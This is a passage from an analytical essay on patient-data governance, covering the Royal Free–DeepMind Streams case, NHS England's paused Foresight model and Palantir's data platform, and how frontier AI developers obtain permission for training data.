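The hospital answered for all this because it was the data controller. Under the 1998 Act the controller was mainly responsible for complying with the law, and Denham accepted that DeepMind was only a processor acting on the trust's instructions. Powles and Hodson had written that DeepMind was arguably a joint controller, because it stored, structured and formatted the data using expertise that the hospital lacked, and the contract left it wide discretion. They cited the regulator's example of a company that tracks hire cars. The car-hire firm sets the overall purpose, but the tracking company decides what to collect and how to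 analyse it, so it is more than a processor.

The argument that DeepMind was a joint controller had some force, but a joint controller needs to have decided something about the purpose of the processing. The national algorithm fixed what Streams calculated, and DeepMind says the trust's clinicians decided which data the app needed. DeepMind would have had a much weaker claim to be a processor if it had started the machine-learning project with the same records.

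Denham did not fine the trust. ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) sets out four things that she asked it to do instead:

- establish a proper legal basis for the project and any future trials;
- explain how it would keep its duty of confidence to patients in future trials;
- complete a privacy impact assessment, with specific steps to ensure transparency;
- commission an audit of the trial, which the Commissioner could publish.

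Streams stayed in use in the meantime. Lawyers disagreed about whether the ICO's ruling was too lenient. Mishcon de Reya, which later acted for the patients who sued, thought that breaches on this scale might have led to a fine near the maximum of £500,000. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, noted in *ICO Ruling on Royal Free and Google DeepMind Trial* (2017) that the trust had promised only to do what the law already required. But a fine required a breach likely to cause "substantial damage or substantial distress", and it is hard to see what damage the tests were likely to do.

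In its 2018 audit, Linklaters found the trust's use of Streams at the time lawful. It also argued that a hospital breaches confidence only if a reasonable clinician's conscience would be troubled. The National Data Guardian (2018) rejected this, saying the test should be what patients expect, and the Commissioner's office thought the audit's approach was out of step with current thinking.

The ICO closed the case in July 2019. Its *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019) reports that the trust had shown that clinical testing required large volumes of data to keep patients safe. The trust had therefore justified the number of records, which it had not done at the time of the 2017 finding. This partly supports the hospital's original position, but its failure to tell patients is harder to excuse.

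### The critics and DeepMind's reply

Powles and Hodson published their article in March 2017, before the ruling. They called the failure to talk to patients "inexcusable", particularly after care.data, and thought a letter or email to patients would have prevented much of the trouble. Their more original point was that most of the limits on DeepMind came from its public assurances rather than its contract, so patients had to rely on the company's word. They did not accuse DeepMind of misusing the data, and said they had no reason to doubt its sincerity.

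In May 2017 DeepMind complained to the journal, alleging 37 errors of fact or unsupported statements and ten breaches of the journal's guidelines. Kun (2018), in *Editorial DeepMind*, printed the whole complaint, gave Powles and Hodson space to answer, and defended the decision to publish them.

Some of the complaint is justified. Powles and Hodson wrote that the Royal Free approached DeepMind about developing software "using patient data", but the evidence suggests that DeepMind developed it without any. DeepMind's medical points about who might need an alert were also reasonable, at least for a working app.

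Other parts of DeepMind's reply don't address the article's argument. DeepMind objected that the article relied on an agreement that had ended 18 weeks before publication, but the trust had sent the records under that agreement. Powles and Hodson had also said that Google's interest in the data remained ambiguous. DeepMind answered by pointing to its talks, website and blog, the kind of assurance the two researchers had said was not enough.

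DeepMind conceded more after the ruling. Suleyman, one of its founders, and King, its clinical lead, admitted in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* (2017) that the first contract "could have been much more detailed" and that not publicising the work had been a mistake. They said the company had thought of Streams as technology for clinicians, not as something accountable to patients, and had underestimated people's fears about a well-known technology company working in health. "We got that wrong," they wrote. King had signed the complaint to the journal seven weeks earlier.

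### Was DeepMind a red herring?

The strangest feature of the ruling is how little of it concerns DeepMind. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, by two lawyers at the firm, calls the company's involvement "in many ways, a red herring". They argue that most of the same faults would have existed if the hospital had built and tested Streams itself. Going through the findings one by one mostly bears them out:

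| Finding | Would it apply to software built in-house? |
|---|---|
| The trust did not tell patients | Yes |
| Testing was not direct care, so implied consent did not cover it | Yes |
| Patients could not object to something they did not know about | Yes |
| The trust did not assess privacy risks first | Yes |
| The trust did not justify using 1.6 million records | Partly, since the hospital already held them but would still have had to justify using them all in a test |
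| The contract set too few limits | No, but it would apply to any contractor |

The Royal Free would have been in the same legal trouble if it had signed the same contract with a small British software firm, because none of the findings depended on the contractor being Google.

The lawyers' argument is about the law, though, and does not show that patients would have felt the same about an in-house app. The company's identity can also affect the legal question indirectly, because implied consent depends on what patients expect. Denham gave the example of a patient who had been to accident and emergency and would not expect a "third party" to have access to the data to test a mobile app. Testing by the hospital's own staff would still have been a surprise, but a smaller one. Caldicott wrote in 2018 that the more unexpected or controversial a use of data is, the more a hospital must do to bring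 it within patients' expectations. On that view, the trust would have had to explain more if it chose Google than if it chose an obscure supplier.

Linklaters' auditors, by contrast, imagined asking an ordinary bus passenger whether a hospital should properly test its computer systems before using them. The passenger would reply, "Oh, of course!" Mourby objects that the question leaves out that the test involved disclosing details such as a patient's HIV status for an unrelated kidney app. The question also doesn't mention Google. Pollsters similarly get different answers depending on whether they name a technology company or only the NHS.

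DeepMind's other work for the NHS is a better test of whether the company itself was the problem. After the Royal Free deal, it agreed research projects with other London medical institutions. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), a group that DeepMind had invited to scrutinise its health work, counted three medical research collaborations apart from Streams. Powles and Hodson, among the company's sharpest critics, wrote that these deals avoided many of the questions the Royal Free deal had raised. The institutions anonymised the data before sending it, obtained research approval before work began, and were clear about the purpose and the amount of data. If Powles and Hodson were right, the company's identity alone cannot explain the Royal Free dispute, because medical research is further from patients' own care than an alert for their doctor. The comparison is imperfect, since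 anonymised data is less sensitive and DeepMind had by then learned from that dispute.

Google's name probably explains much of the attention. About 1,500 outside organisations had completed the same NHS security self-assessment as DeepMind, and commercial firms routinely host medical records without making the news. The name also appealed to the hospital. In the memorandum of understanding, the trust's reasons for the partnership included "reputational gain from a strategic alliance" with DeepMind. Nobody seems to have surveyed the 1.6 million patients, so it is impossible to say how many objected to Google's involvement and how many to the secrecy. But if the trust had told them at the start, as the law required, those who minded Google's involvement could have objected then.

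### From DeepMind to Google Health

DeepMind had tried to reassure people that it was separate from Google, saying repeatedly that the Royal Free's data would "never be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". Powles and Hodson pointed out that almost nothing in the agreement gave this legal force, even though Google had signed it. DeepMind had also presented its closeness to Google as an advantage. medConfidential's *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017) quotes DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman telling the *Guardian* in May 2016 that "as Googlers" his team had the best infrastructure for managing sensitive data.

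In November 2018 DeepMind and Google announced that Streams and the team behind it would move to Google's new health division. The Royal Free told Digital Health (*Royal Free*, 2018) that it would remain in control of the data and that "nothing will change without our consent". In September 2019 it replaced its DeepMind contracts with new ones with Google Health UK. The Commissioner's office had warned hospitals that used Streams not to rely only on the contract and Google's legal duties, but also to make their own checks, such as audits.

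Whether this broke DeepMind's promise depends on how the promise is read. There is no evidence that anyone linked a patient's record to a Google account or used it for advertising, and the promise may have been meant to rule out only those uses. But Streams was now a Google product, and the hospital's records were associated with it. A patient who had accepted DeepMind because it was separate from Google would have had good reason to feel misled.

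The hospital could have refused the transfer, because it was the controller and its contract was with DeepMind. Patients could not, because the consent that the trust had promised to protect was its own, not theirs. So the holder's position mattered more than it seemed to in 2015. The company's promise about its own structure lasted less than three years, but the trust kept its right to decide who processed the records after the change.

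Nurses reported that the Streams app saved them up to two hours a day, and Caldicott accepted that it helped staff find patients who needed attention. But the trust stopped using it to detect kidney injury in about November 2019, two months after signing with Google Health, and stopped using it altogether by the end of January 2023.

### The patients' claim

Andrew Prismall, who had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free Hospital, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people whose records were involved. He claimed that the companies had misused private information by obtaining the records under a contract that allowed uses beyond direct care, storing them before the Streams app was in use, and using them to develop the app and advance their commercial prospects. He sought damages only for patients' loss of control over their information.

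In a representative claim, everybody in the group must have "the same interest". After the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Lloyd v Google*, both sides agreed that this meant every one of the 1.6 million had to have a realistic chance of winning. The High Court therefore had to consider the weakest claim that any member might have. Mourby describes the imaginary patient with that claim as someone who went to hospital with a minor complaint that carried no stigma, might have left without seeing a doctor, and had already made the visit public, perhaps on social media. Such a patient had no realistic prospect of showing a reasonable expectation of privacy, so in May 2023 the judge struck out the claim for everyone.

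The Court of Appeal upheld the decision on 11 December 2024, but did not find that the companies had behaved properly. The judges said their ruling was not about whether individual patients had valid claims, and both sides accepted that such claims might succeed if patients brought them in time. The judges also said that patients can normally expect identifiable information in their medical notes to be private. BCLP's *Court of Appeal considers the test for CPR 19.8 representative actions* (2025) quotes their view that group claims like Prismall's are "always going to be very difficult to bring", because each person's circumstances matter.

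The Commissioner and the High Court therefore reached opposite conclusions about what patients could expect. Denham had asked what an ordinary patient would think, while the judge had to ask about the least affected patient. Mourby argues that when an organisation uses identifiable records for anything but the patient's care, courts should presume the records are private unless the organisation produces evidence to the contrary.

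The appeal appears to have ended the case. ICLR's *Prismall v Google UK Ltd*, an entry in an index of law reports, lists no later ruling, and 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* says the appeal ruling probably ended representative claims over personal information generally. The Commissioner had ruled only on the hospital's conduct. Prismall had sued the companies but not the hospital, and no court has decided whether Google and DeepMind misused the records. A patient who wants a ruling on that would have to sue alone, probably for a small sum.

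## Is a trusted holder free to train AI or hire any contractor?

The Royal Free dispute involved a well-known company, a disputed purpose and a failure to tell patients, so we can't tell from it which mattered most. Two later disputes, both over projects that NHS England was in charge of, come closer to separating the effect of the company from that of the purpose. In one, university researchers trained an AI model on patient records that no company could see. In the other, hospitals used software for fairly routine management, but it came from Palantir, an American company with many political opponents.

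### An AI model of England's medical histories

Foresight is a generative model, meaning it produces new sequences based on patterns it has learned. Researchers at University College London and King's College London developed it, and NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* compares it to an "auto-complete function for medical timelines". *Foresight* (2022) describes an earlier version that used hospital records. Software converted the medical terms in doctors' notes into standard codes, and the model forecast each patient's later disorders, drugs and procedures.

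The national version used records that were already coded. Ellershaw (2025), one of the developers, explained in *Foresight* that the team turned each patient's history into a series of tokens, the units a language model reads. The vocabulary had about 40,000 tokens, including codes for diagnoses, operations and medicines. During training, the model repeatedly predicted the next token in a patient's history. To make a forecast, it starts from one person's history and generates many continuations. If 12 out of 100 included a heart attack within a year, the estimated risk would be 12%.

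NHS England says the training data covered 57 million people and more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. The developers' figures vary. Ellershaw gave about 8 billion events, while *Foresight-SDE*, by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, reports 13 billion events and 51 million patients.

Ball (2025) reported in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that Foresight used Llama 2, Meta's openly available model, and that Meta gained no access to patient data. Meta had published the model's design and learned parameters, and using a published design doesn't give its designer access to the data. According to Ellershaw, the researchers used a Llama design but started from random parameters, so everything Foresight learned came from NHS records. Foresight was also far smaller, with 243 million parameters compared with 7 billion in the smallest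 Llama 2.

Training took four days on eight graphics processors inside NHS England's secure data environment. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power, but NHS England says neither could see the data, the model or its outputs.

### Why NHS England paused it

In the polls, people trust the NHS and university researchers more than almost anyone else with health data. Foresight still ran into trouble within weeks of its launch in May 2025, because its training data included GP records that NHS England had collected during the pandemic for COVID-19 purposes only.

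On 29 May a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners emailed NHS England to recommend pausing the project and asking the ICO to examine it. The committee said it had not known that the pandemic data had been used to train an AI model, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). NHS England paused the project within a week.

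Whether Foresight broke the COVID-19 limit depends on how broadly one reads the limit. The researchers planned to test the model on the pandemic's "direct and indirect" effects, including the risk of about 1,500 diseases. If indirect effects count, almost any illness in 2023 could fall within the limit. Ellershaw's first stated aim was to show that the NHS could train AI on national data at scale, and the team also suggested using the model to forecast demand for care. These are reasonable aims, but few GPs would have expected them when they supplied records for pandemic research.

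The approval process was also weak. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the ICO, says that NHS England had approved an umbrella project on heart disease and COVID-19. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), the charity that ran the project, then had its own board approve individual studies. medConfidential found no sign that the GP bodies' advisory group had reviewed Foresight, although NHS England's rules required it to.

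medConfidential is a campaign group, but NHS England's response supports part of its complaint. In June 2025 NHS England scrapped this approval route. Its own advisers then looked at the projects that HDR UK had approved but not yet started, and did not support most of them.

The British Heart Foundation's data science centre at HDR UK arranged the researchers' access. The foundation stressed that the project went through rigorous approval and that the data and the model stayed under NHS control. These safeguards should reassure people who fear a leak, but not a GP who thinks the data had a narrower purpose. The foundation also argued that data on the whole population would improve predictions for rare conditions.

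The training data probably included some 3 million people who had used the national data opt-out, because the opt-out did not apply to pandemic uses. If Foresight was not really a pandemic project, it should probably have left them out. Retraining the model without them would take only about four more days.

The model has not returned to use. NHS England still lists the project as paused, and medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says that nobody has submitted it for approval. A 2026 preprint about the model contains no results because, before the pause, the team had not asked for any outputs to be checked and released. The researchers may have seen good results inside the secure environment, but outsiders can't check them.

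The ICO does not appear to have published a finding. ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) shows only that the ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when responding to a request for it. NHS England's investigation report does not seem to be public either.

### What Palantir may do with NHS data

The Federated Data Platform links information such as waiting lists, operating theatre schedules and discharge plans. NHS England's *Contract explainer* says that the organisation chose a consortium led by Palantir in November 2023, and that the contract began in March 2024 and can last up to seven years. The consortium also includes Accenture and PwC. The contract is worth up to £330 million.

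Palantir is a processor. Gillian Merron, a health minister, told the House of Lords in March 2026 that it "operates strictly under the instruction of NHS England" and does not own or control the data (Hansard, *NHS*, 2026). On this account, Palantir may run the software and handle records only as NHS England directs, so it may not sell the records or use them for its own purposes, including training a model for other customers.

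Palantir's staff can see identifiable patient data despite these limits. NHS England admitted in July 2026 that its paperwork had not disclosed this, as Stan (2026) reported in *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data*. Their access does not show that anybody misused the data, since engineers often need some access to keep a system working. But NHS England had been asking people to trust rules it had not fully described.

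Most hospitals have signed up to the platform. A written answer from the UK Parliament lists 168 NHS trusts and 24 groups of integrated care boards, which plan local services. This is weak evidence that hospitals trust Palantir. Ministers say they have not formally mandated the platform, but national planning guidance reinforces its role, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS England* (2026). Hospitals that have signed up may also make little use of the software.

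The two sides also disagree on whether the platform works. *NHS data counters claims that £330m Palantir deal has led to "no improvement"* (Koopman, 2026) reports NHS figures in which a hospital tool cut delays by as much as 28%. Foxglove, a campaign group that opposes the contract, says that a third of trusts using the tools now carry out fewer operations than before. Neither figure settles the question, because 28% is the best result and the number of operations a hospital carries out can fall for many reasons unrelated to software.

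### Objections to the company itself

Many of the objections to Palantir would apply whatever the platform did. In *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, Hegarty (2026) writes for Foxglove that Palantir has supported US immigration agents and the Israeli military, and that its co-founder Peter Thiel does not think freedom and democracy are compatible. He concludes that the company can't be trusted with health data. The Lowdown's *Calls to cut links with Palantir, as benefits shrink and costs rise* (2026) reports that party organisers blocked a Labour conference motion that called for the contract to be cancelled because of Palantir's links with the Israeli military.

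Some of these objections are about data. A person who thinks Palantir helps governments track people may reasonably fear for her own records. Other objections are about public money going to a company whose other work people oppose. These would apply almost as well if Palantir sold hospital beds to the NHS, so no rule about data access could answer them. Foxglove also fears that the NHS will become unable to replace Palantir, which is a risk with any dominant supplier.

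Few polls name the company, and in Understanding Patient Data's survey, far more people said that stories about Palantir made them more likely to opt out than later opted out. The minister James Frith blamed about 60,000 opt-outs on mistrust of Palantir, but these would raise the total by less than 2%. The 2021 plan to collect GP records led to more than a million opt-outs, though it did not depend on an unpopular supplier.

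This rough comparison suggests that using data for a wider purpose can provoke more people to act than hiring a disliked contractor. But the 2021 plan gave people a reason to act quickly and got enormous publicity, and some of Palantir's opponents may have known that the national opt-out does not cover the company's platform.

### A contract that is hard to end

The first three years of the contract end in March 2027, and ministers spent much of 2026 reviewing whether to continue. Hegarty (2026), in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, quotes a report that the review found it impractical to replace Palantir within four months. He points out that Palantir must provide up to 24 months of support if the contract ends. The four-month deadline was therefore a weaker reason to extend the contract than it seemed, though hospitals would still have had to change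 systems during the support period.

On 16 November 2026 Frith told MPs that the contract would continue until 2029, calling the extension "a bridge, not the destination". Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, reports that the search for a new contractor will begin in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. Foreign firms will be able to bid, but Frith did not say whether Palantir could. Palantir called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS".

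The NHS would have little time to change contractors. EveryDoctor's *Palantir and the NHS*, from a doctors' campaign group, says the extension ends in March 2029. An 18-month search started in July 2027 would end in January 2029, leaving only about two months to move 168 trusts to a new system. A search started after about September 2027 would overrun the contract, and one started in December would run until June 2029. The NHS may then need the transition support that Foxglove described, or another extension. As the controller, NHS England has the legal right to choose its contractor, but that right becomes less useful in practice as hospitals depend more on the current one.

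### The Single Patient Record

The government's plan to bring each person's NHS records together in a Single Patient Record again raises the question of the supplier. MPs asked about it and about data privacy when they debated the Health Bill, according to HTN's *Health Bill in House of Commons draws questions on data privacy, inequalities* (2026). James Murray, then health secretary, presented the bill as a way to modernise the NHS and reduce inequalities.

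Ali (2026), a trainee GP in London, argues in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that two changes threaten patients' trust. The NHS increasingly relies on foreign technology over which UK law has limited reach, and the government proposes to move control of patient records from clinicians to politicians.

The two changes matter more together. A GP practice that distrusts a supplier can often refuse to share its patients' records, but it could not refuse if ministers took over that decision. *Palantir's NHS platform expands into GP patient data sharing* (Nicholson, 2026) reports that the platform has already begun to take in data from five GP surgeries.

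A change of controller does not necessarily alarm people. Participants in NHS England's deliberations wanted to take these decisions away from GP practices, but they wanted the new bodies to have some independence from politicians. Ali objects to politicians having control, so an independent body might answer that objection, though it would not answer the worry about foreign law.

### Holder and purpose in the two disputes

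Foresight shows that a trusted holder can still lose support by using data for a new purpose. No company had access to the data, the researchers were from universities, and the records never left the NHS's system, yet the project stopped. The doctors also complained that nobody had told them, so the case can't show how they would have reacted if NHS England had asked first. It also doesn't show what patients thought, because nobody seems to have polled them.

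Palantir's case is better evidence that the contractor's identity matters. The platform's main uses are close to ordinary care and the NHS remains the controller, but people still object to Palantir by name. Hegarty doesn't mention Accenture or PwC, and Amazon's role in Foresight drew much less criticism than Palantir's role in the platform. People therefore seem to be judging Palantir more than companies in general.

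NHS England paused Foresight in days but kept Palantir for at least two more years. Pausing a research project disrupts no hospital, while removing Palantir's platform could disrupt many, so the contrast doesn't show that what the data is used for matters more than who handles it. The remedies also differ. NHS England could answer much of the criticism of Foresight by submitting it for proper review, telling GPs and patients, and retraining the model without data from people who have opted out. Tighter controls might satisfy people who fear what Palantir could do with their records, but only a different supplier would satisfy people who object to paying the company.

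## What permission do frontier AI developers have for the data they train on?

In the NHS disputes, one public body controlled the records, and critics could compare its actions with an existing limit. Frontier developers gather data from many sources, with varying permission to use it. Often nobody has asked the people the data describes for their permission.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* and Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* list nearly the same sources: the public internet, datasets from other organisations, and material from users and paid workers. Meta also has the posts on Facebook and Instagram. The main sources differ in who gives permission:

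| Source | Who gives permission | What people in the data can do |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | Nobody, though a website's owner can tell developers' programs to stay away | Object afterwards, in some countries |
| Posts on the developer's own platform | Nobody, if the company relies on a legal basis other than consent | Object, or make their posts private |
| Conversations with a chatbot | The user, through a setting | Switch the setting off, if they are the user |
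| Bought or licensed datasets | The organisation that supplies the dataset | Usually little, unless that organisation gives them a choice |
| Connected sources, such as email or health records | The user, who lets the chatbot read them | Disconnect them, if they are the user |

Developers therefore ask only their own users for permission, if they ask at all. A person who appears in a forum post, a purchased dataset or a friend's email has usually not agreed to the use of that data for training.

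### Websites that withdrew permission

Developers collect web pages with crawlers, programs that visit pages and copy them. A website's owner can post a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers that may visit and the pages they may copy. Owners began using it in the 1990s, mainly to keep search engines from overloading their servers or copying useless pages. Obeying it is voluntary. OpenAI tells owners they can use it to block GPTBot, the crawler that gathers its training data. Anthropic has said its crawler respects such requests and does not enter password-protected pages.

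In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) measured how many website owners had refused permission. They sampled about 14,000 of the websites behind three public collections of web text that developers widely use (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma). From an internet archive, they recovered each site's robots.txt file and terms of service for each month from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site's text as restricted if the site completely shut out at least one of the main AI developers or web archives.

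The share of text in the three collections that was restricted rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% by April 2024. Among the largest sites, it rose in a year from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, depending on the collection. News sites had the largest increase, from 3% to nearly 45%.

Website owners blocked some AI developers more than others. Among the largest sites in C4, those that shut out OpenAI held 25.9% of the text, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta. The pages and the purpose were much the same, so the differences could reflect owners' views of each developer. They could also reflect which crawlers owners had heard of, because an owner who wants to block only AI crawlers has to list each one by name. Longpre and colleagues think the differences favour less widely known developers. Meta is well known, so its low figure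 may mean that few owners knew about its crawler.

Site owners also can't use robots.txt to set detailed conditions, such as allowing academic research but forbidding commercial products. Terms of service can set such conditions, and 45% of the text in C4 came from sites whose terms restricted crawling, but most crawlers ignore those terms. Longpre and colleagues found that a site's terms and its robots.txt file often contradicted each other.

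Most of these refusals also came too late to affect the collections that Longpre and colleagues studied. C4 dates from April 2019, and RefinedWeb ends in February 2023, before OpenAI introduced GPTBot. Blocking a crawler prevents future visits but does not remove the text from copies developers already have. The researchers decline to say whether an owner's earlier silence amounted to consent.

Longpre and colleagues forecast that a further 2% to 4% of the text would become restricted by April 2025. Blocking has since become easier. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, began asking new customers whether to let AI crawlers in and blocking them by default, so crawlers need the owner's permission on those sites. But a forum's owner may still admit a crawler that its members would refuse.

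### Conversations with a chatbot

Consumer conversations are the one large source of training data for which developers could easily ask permission. However, OpenAI trains on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts by default, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on*. A user who objects has to turn off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone." Opting out covers only new conversations, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, which OpenAI updated in March 2026.

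Under an earlier version of its privacy policy, Anthropic did not train on users' chats unless they opted in or reported the material, or its systems flagged a chat for a safety review. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced a change that August. Users of its chatbot, Claude, had to say whether Anthropic could train on their chats, and after a deadline they could not continue without answering. *Updates to our Privacy Policy* shows that the company moved the start date from 28 September to 8 October. For people who agreed, Anthropic also extended the time it keeps their data from 30 days to five years.

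Anthropic says its policy on training with Claude chats gives users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, calls it a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may use the chats unless the user disables the setting. Both descriptions could be accurate if users saw a setting that was already on. Requiring users to answer before they continue is better than relying on silence, because everyone who continues has at least seen the question. But leaving a preselected setting on would not be the "clear affirmative act" that UK law requires for consent.

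These were the two companies' terms in late 2026:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | Conversations may train models unless the user opts out | Conversations may train models if the setting is on |
| What refusing covers | New conversations | New and stored chats, but not training that has started or finished |
| Private mode, never used to improve models | Temporary chats | Incognito chats |
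| Deleted chats | Gone within 30 days, unless OpenAI has already de-identified them or must keep them for legal or security reasons | Gone within 30 days, with exceptions for legal reasons and breaches of its rules |
| Data kept for training | No fixed period | Up to five years, de-identified |
| Business customers | No training by default | Separate commercial terms, which the 2025 change did not affect |

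According to ConductAtlas, an automated service that archives companies' terms, OpenAI's current US privacy policy took effect on 10 September 2026. Anthropic's policy has the same date, and ConductAtlas found it still in place on 21 October.

Users who refuse training could easily miss the exceptions. If somebody clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under one of Claude's answers, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. So a user who has switched training off still hands over a conversation by rating an answer in it. Anthropic may also use chats that its systems flag as breaking its rules to train the models that its safety team uses. It keeps flagged chats for up to two years, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*.

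Agreeing to training can also allow people to read the conversations, which users may not expect. Unless a user has opted out, OpenAI allows some staff and contractors to read their conversations to improve its models. It asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want anyone to review.

OpenAI does not train on data from its business, education and healthcare services unless the customer chooses to share it. So if a doctor enters a patient's cholesterol result into a hospital's ChatGPT for Healthcare account, OpenAI will not train on it by default, but if the patient pastes the same result into her own ChatGPT account, OpenAI may train on it unless she has opted out.

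The difference probably comes from bargaining power and the law. A hospital is responsible for its patients' records and is unlikely to sign a contract that lets a supplier train on them by default, while individuals have to accept standard terms. Anthropic describes itself as a processor when it handles personal data for commercial customers, which makes the customer the controller.

### Email and health records

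Chatbots can now read a user's other accounts. OpenAI does not train its general models on data that ChatGPT takes directly from connected Google apps, even if the user has left training on. Anthropic excludes the raw content of connected sources such as Google Drive, but may use anything the user copies into a chat. These limits also protect people who never agreed to anything, since the emails in a connected account were usually written by someone other than the user.

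OpenAI changed its rules for health records during 2026. In January, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) offered early users a separate space where they could connect medical records, and promised not to train its foundation models on conversations there. Testers had more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT, so OpenAI let the chatbot use connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 23 July, extended the promise to cover the connected records and any conversation that used them, whatever the user's training setting.

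OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice*, as updated on 19 November, keeps only the first half of that promise. OpenAI still doesn't train on the synced records, but it may now train on conversations that refer to them, and on content derived from them, depending on the user's settings. It says this is to make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant". Because personal accounts have training on by default, a user who connected her records in July and never opened her settings may now be contributing conversations about her test results to training. OpenAI says it may notify people of material changes, for example by email, but does not promise to.

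Abandoning the separate space made the original promise harder to keep, because health information could then appear in a chat about restaurants. OpenAI could still have excluded those chats, as it had said it would. The wider promise lasted less than four months. DeepMind's assurance that its NHS work was separate from Google lasted much longer.

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message. The company that carries it is technically unable to read it, rather than merely promising not to. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) concludes that using such messages to train a model that serves other users would break the guarantee that outsiders learn nothing about a message, not even its first letter. A shared model might reveal far more than that.

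In March 2025, the major platforms kept encrypted messages out of training, but Knodel and colleagues warned then that companies short of good data might reconsider. They recommend that AI assistants in messaging apps stay off until users opt in. Even then, one member of a group chat who turns on an assistant may expose everyone else's messages.

### Legitimate interests and the right to object

In the EU and the UK, a company needs a legal basis to use personal data, even if the data is public. OpenAI's basis for using the personal information in its training data is legitimate interests, which does not require consent. It does require a legitimate purpose, a real need for the data, and a judgement that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh the company's. OpenAI argues that its models support accessibility tools, education and scientific research, and that building them requires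 large amounts of data. It also filters out sites that gather personal information and says it does not use training data to build profiles of people.

People can object to the use of their data, but it takes effort. OpenAI asks for their name, relevant web addresses or examples of what the model said about them, and sometimes proof of identity. It may then weigh the objection against freedom of expression and the public interest. Anthropic tries to meet objections but warns that people's rights are "limited" and that acting on them in training data is complex. Someone who does not know which of her old posts a crawler copied can hardly supply their web addresses. If the model has already learned from those posts, a successful objection is more likely to change what it says about her than what it learned.

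Germany's Higher Regional Court of Cologne considered legitimate interests in May 2025, when a consumer organisation asked it to stop Meta from training on European users' public posts. The court refused an urgent order. Its preliminary view was that Meta had a legitimate purpose that it could not achieve as well in a less intrusive way. It also gave weight to Meta having told users about the training and to their being able to object or make their posts private.

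That reasoning is weaker if users missed Meta's notice, and most of those in noyb's survey did not remember receiving one. The right to object also does little for people without accounts who appear in other people's posts. Because the decision came in urgent proceedings, it did not finally settle whether the training was lawful.

In the United States, companies generally do not need a legal basis before they use personal data, so the main limits are state privacy laws and what a company has told its users. Knodel and colleagues report that the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, has raised concerns about companies quietly changing their terms to train on data they already hold.

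Some states protect health data more strictly. OpenAI's health notice refers to laws in Washington and Nevada, and in January 2026 Anthropic added a policy for users in states with such laws. OpenAI offers the right to object to training only to people in "certain jurisdictions", so two people quoted on the same web page may have different rights.

### People who would refuse if they could

Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers about their part in building AI for *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*. They describe a "reluctant data contributor" as somebody who would withdraw their data from training if they knew enough and had the chance. Several interviewees fitted this description. Maddie, a researcher at a non-profit, realised that her public blog posts were probably training data. She said "unknowing, perhaps unwilling participants"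 had made most of this data.

Sabrina, a volunteer moderator, knew that developers were training AI on her online community's discussions. She could leave or accept the training, and she did not want to leave people who meant a lot to her. She therefore rejected the idea that staying amounted to consent.

The interviewees were unusually well informed because Ajmani and colleagues recruited through researchers' groups, campaigners' mailing lists and moderators' forums. Sabrina, a moderator, said many other moderators had not thought about AI training. The interviews can't show how many would object if they knew about it.

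Complaints on social media cover many more people. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and identified 575,000 about harms from AI. About 74,000 of these concerned privacy, and training without consent was one of the four kinds of privacy complaint. People described "horror" at learning that a company was training on their data. Some said opting out was needlessly obscure or their settings had changed back after an update, and others looked for filters to keep their personal files out of training.

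These posts can't show how common the objection is, because Rowe and colleagues searched for complaints, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American. In a check of 100 posts, about three in ten of those the model had labelled as describing harm did not describe any. Nobody verified that any settings had reset. Still, when Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with an expert list of AI risks, complaints about consent to training were among the specific harms missing from the list. Most of the researchers work for Google, which trains models itself.

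Rowe and colleagues had a similar problem, since they had not asked permission from the people whose posts they analysed. They acknowledge that publishing a post does not imply consent to research. They released only summaries of the posts and used a language model service whose provider guaranteed not to train on the posts.

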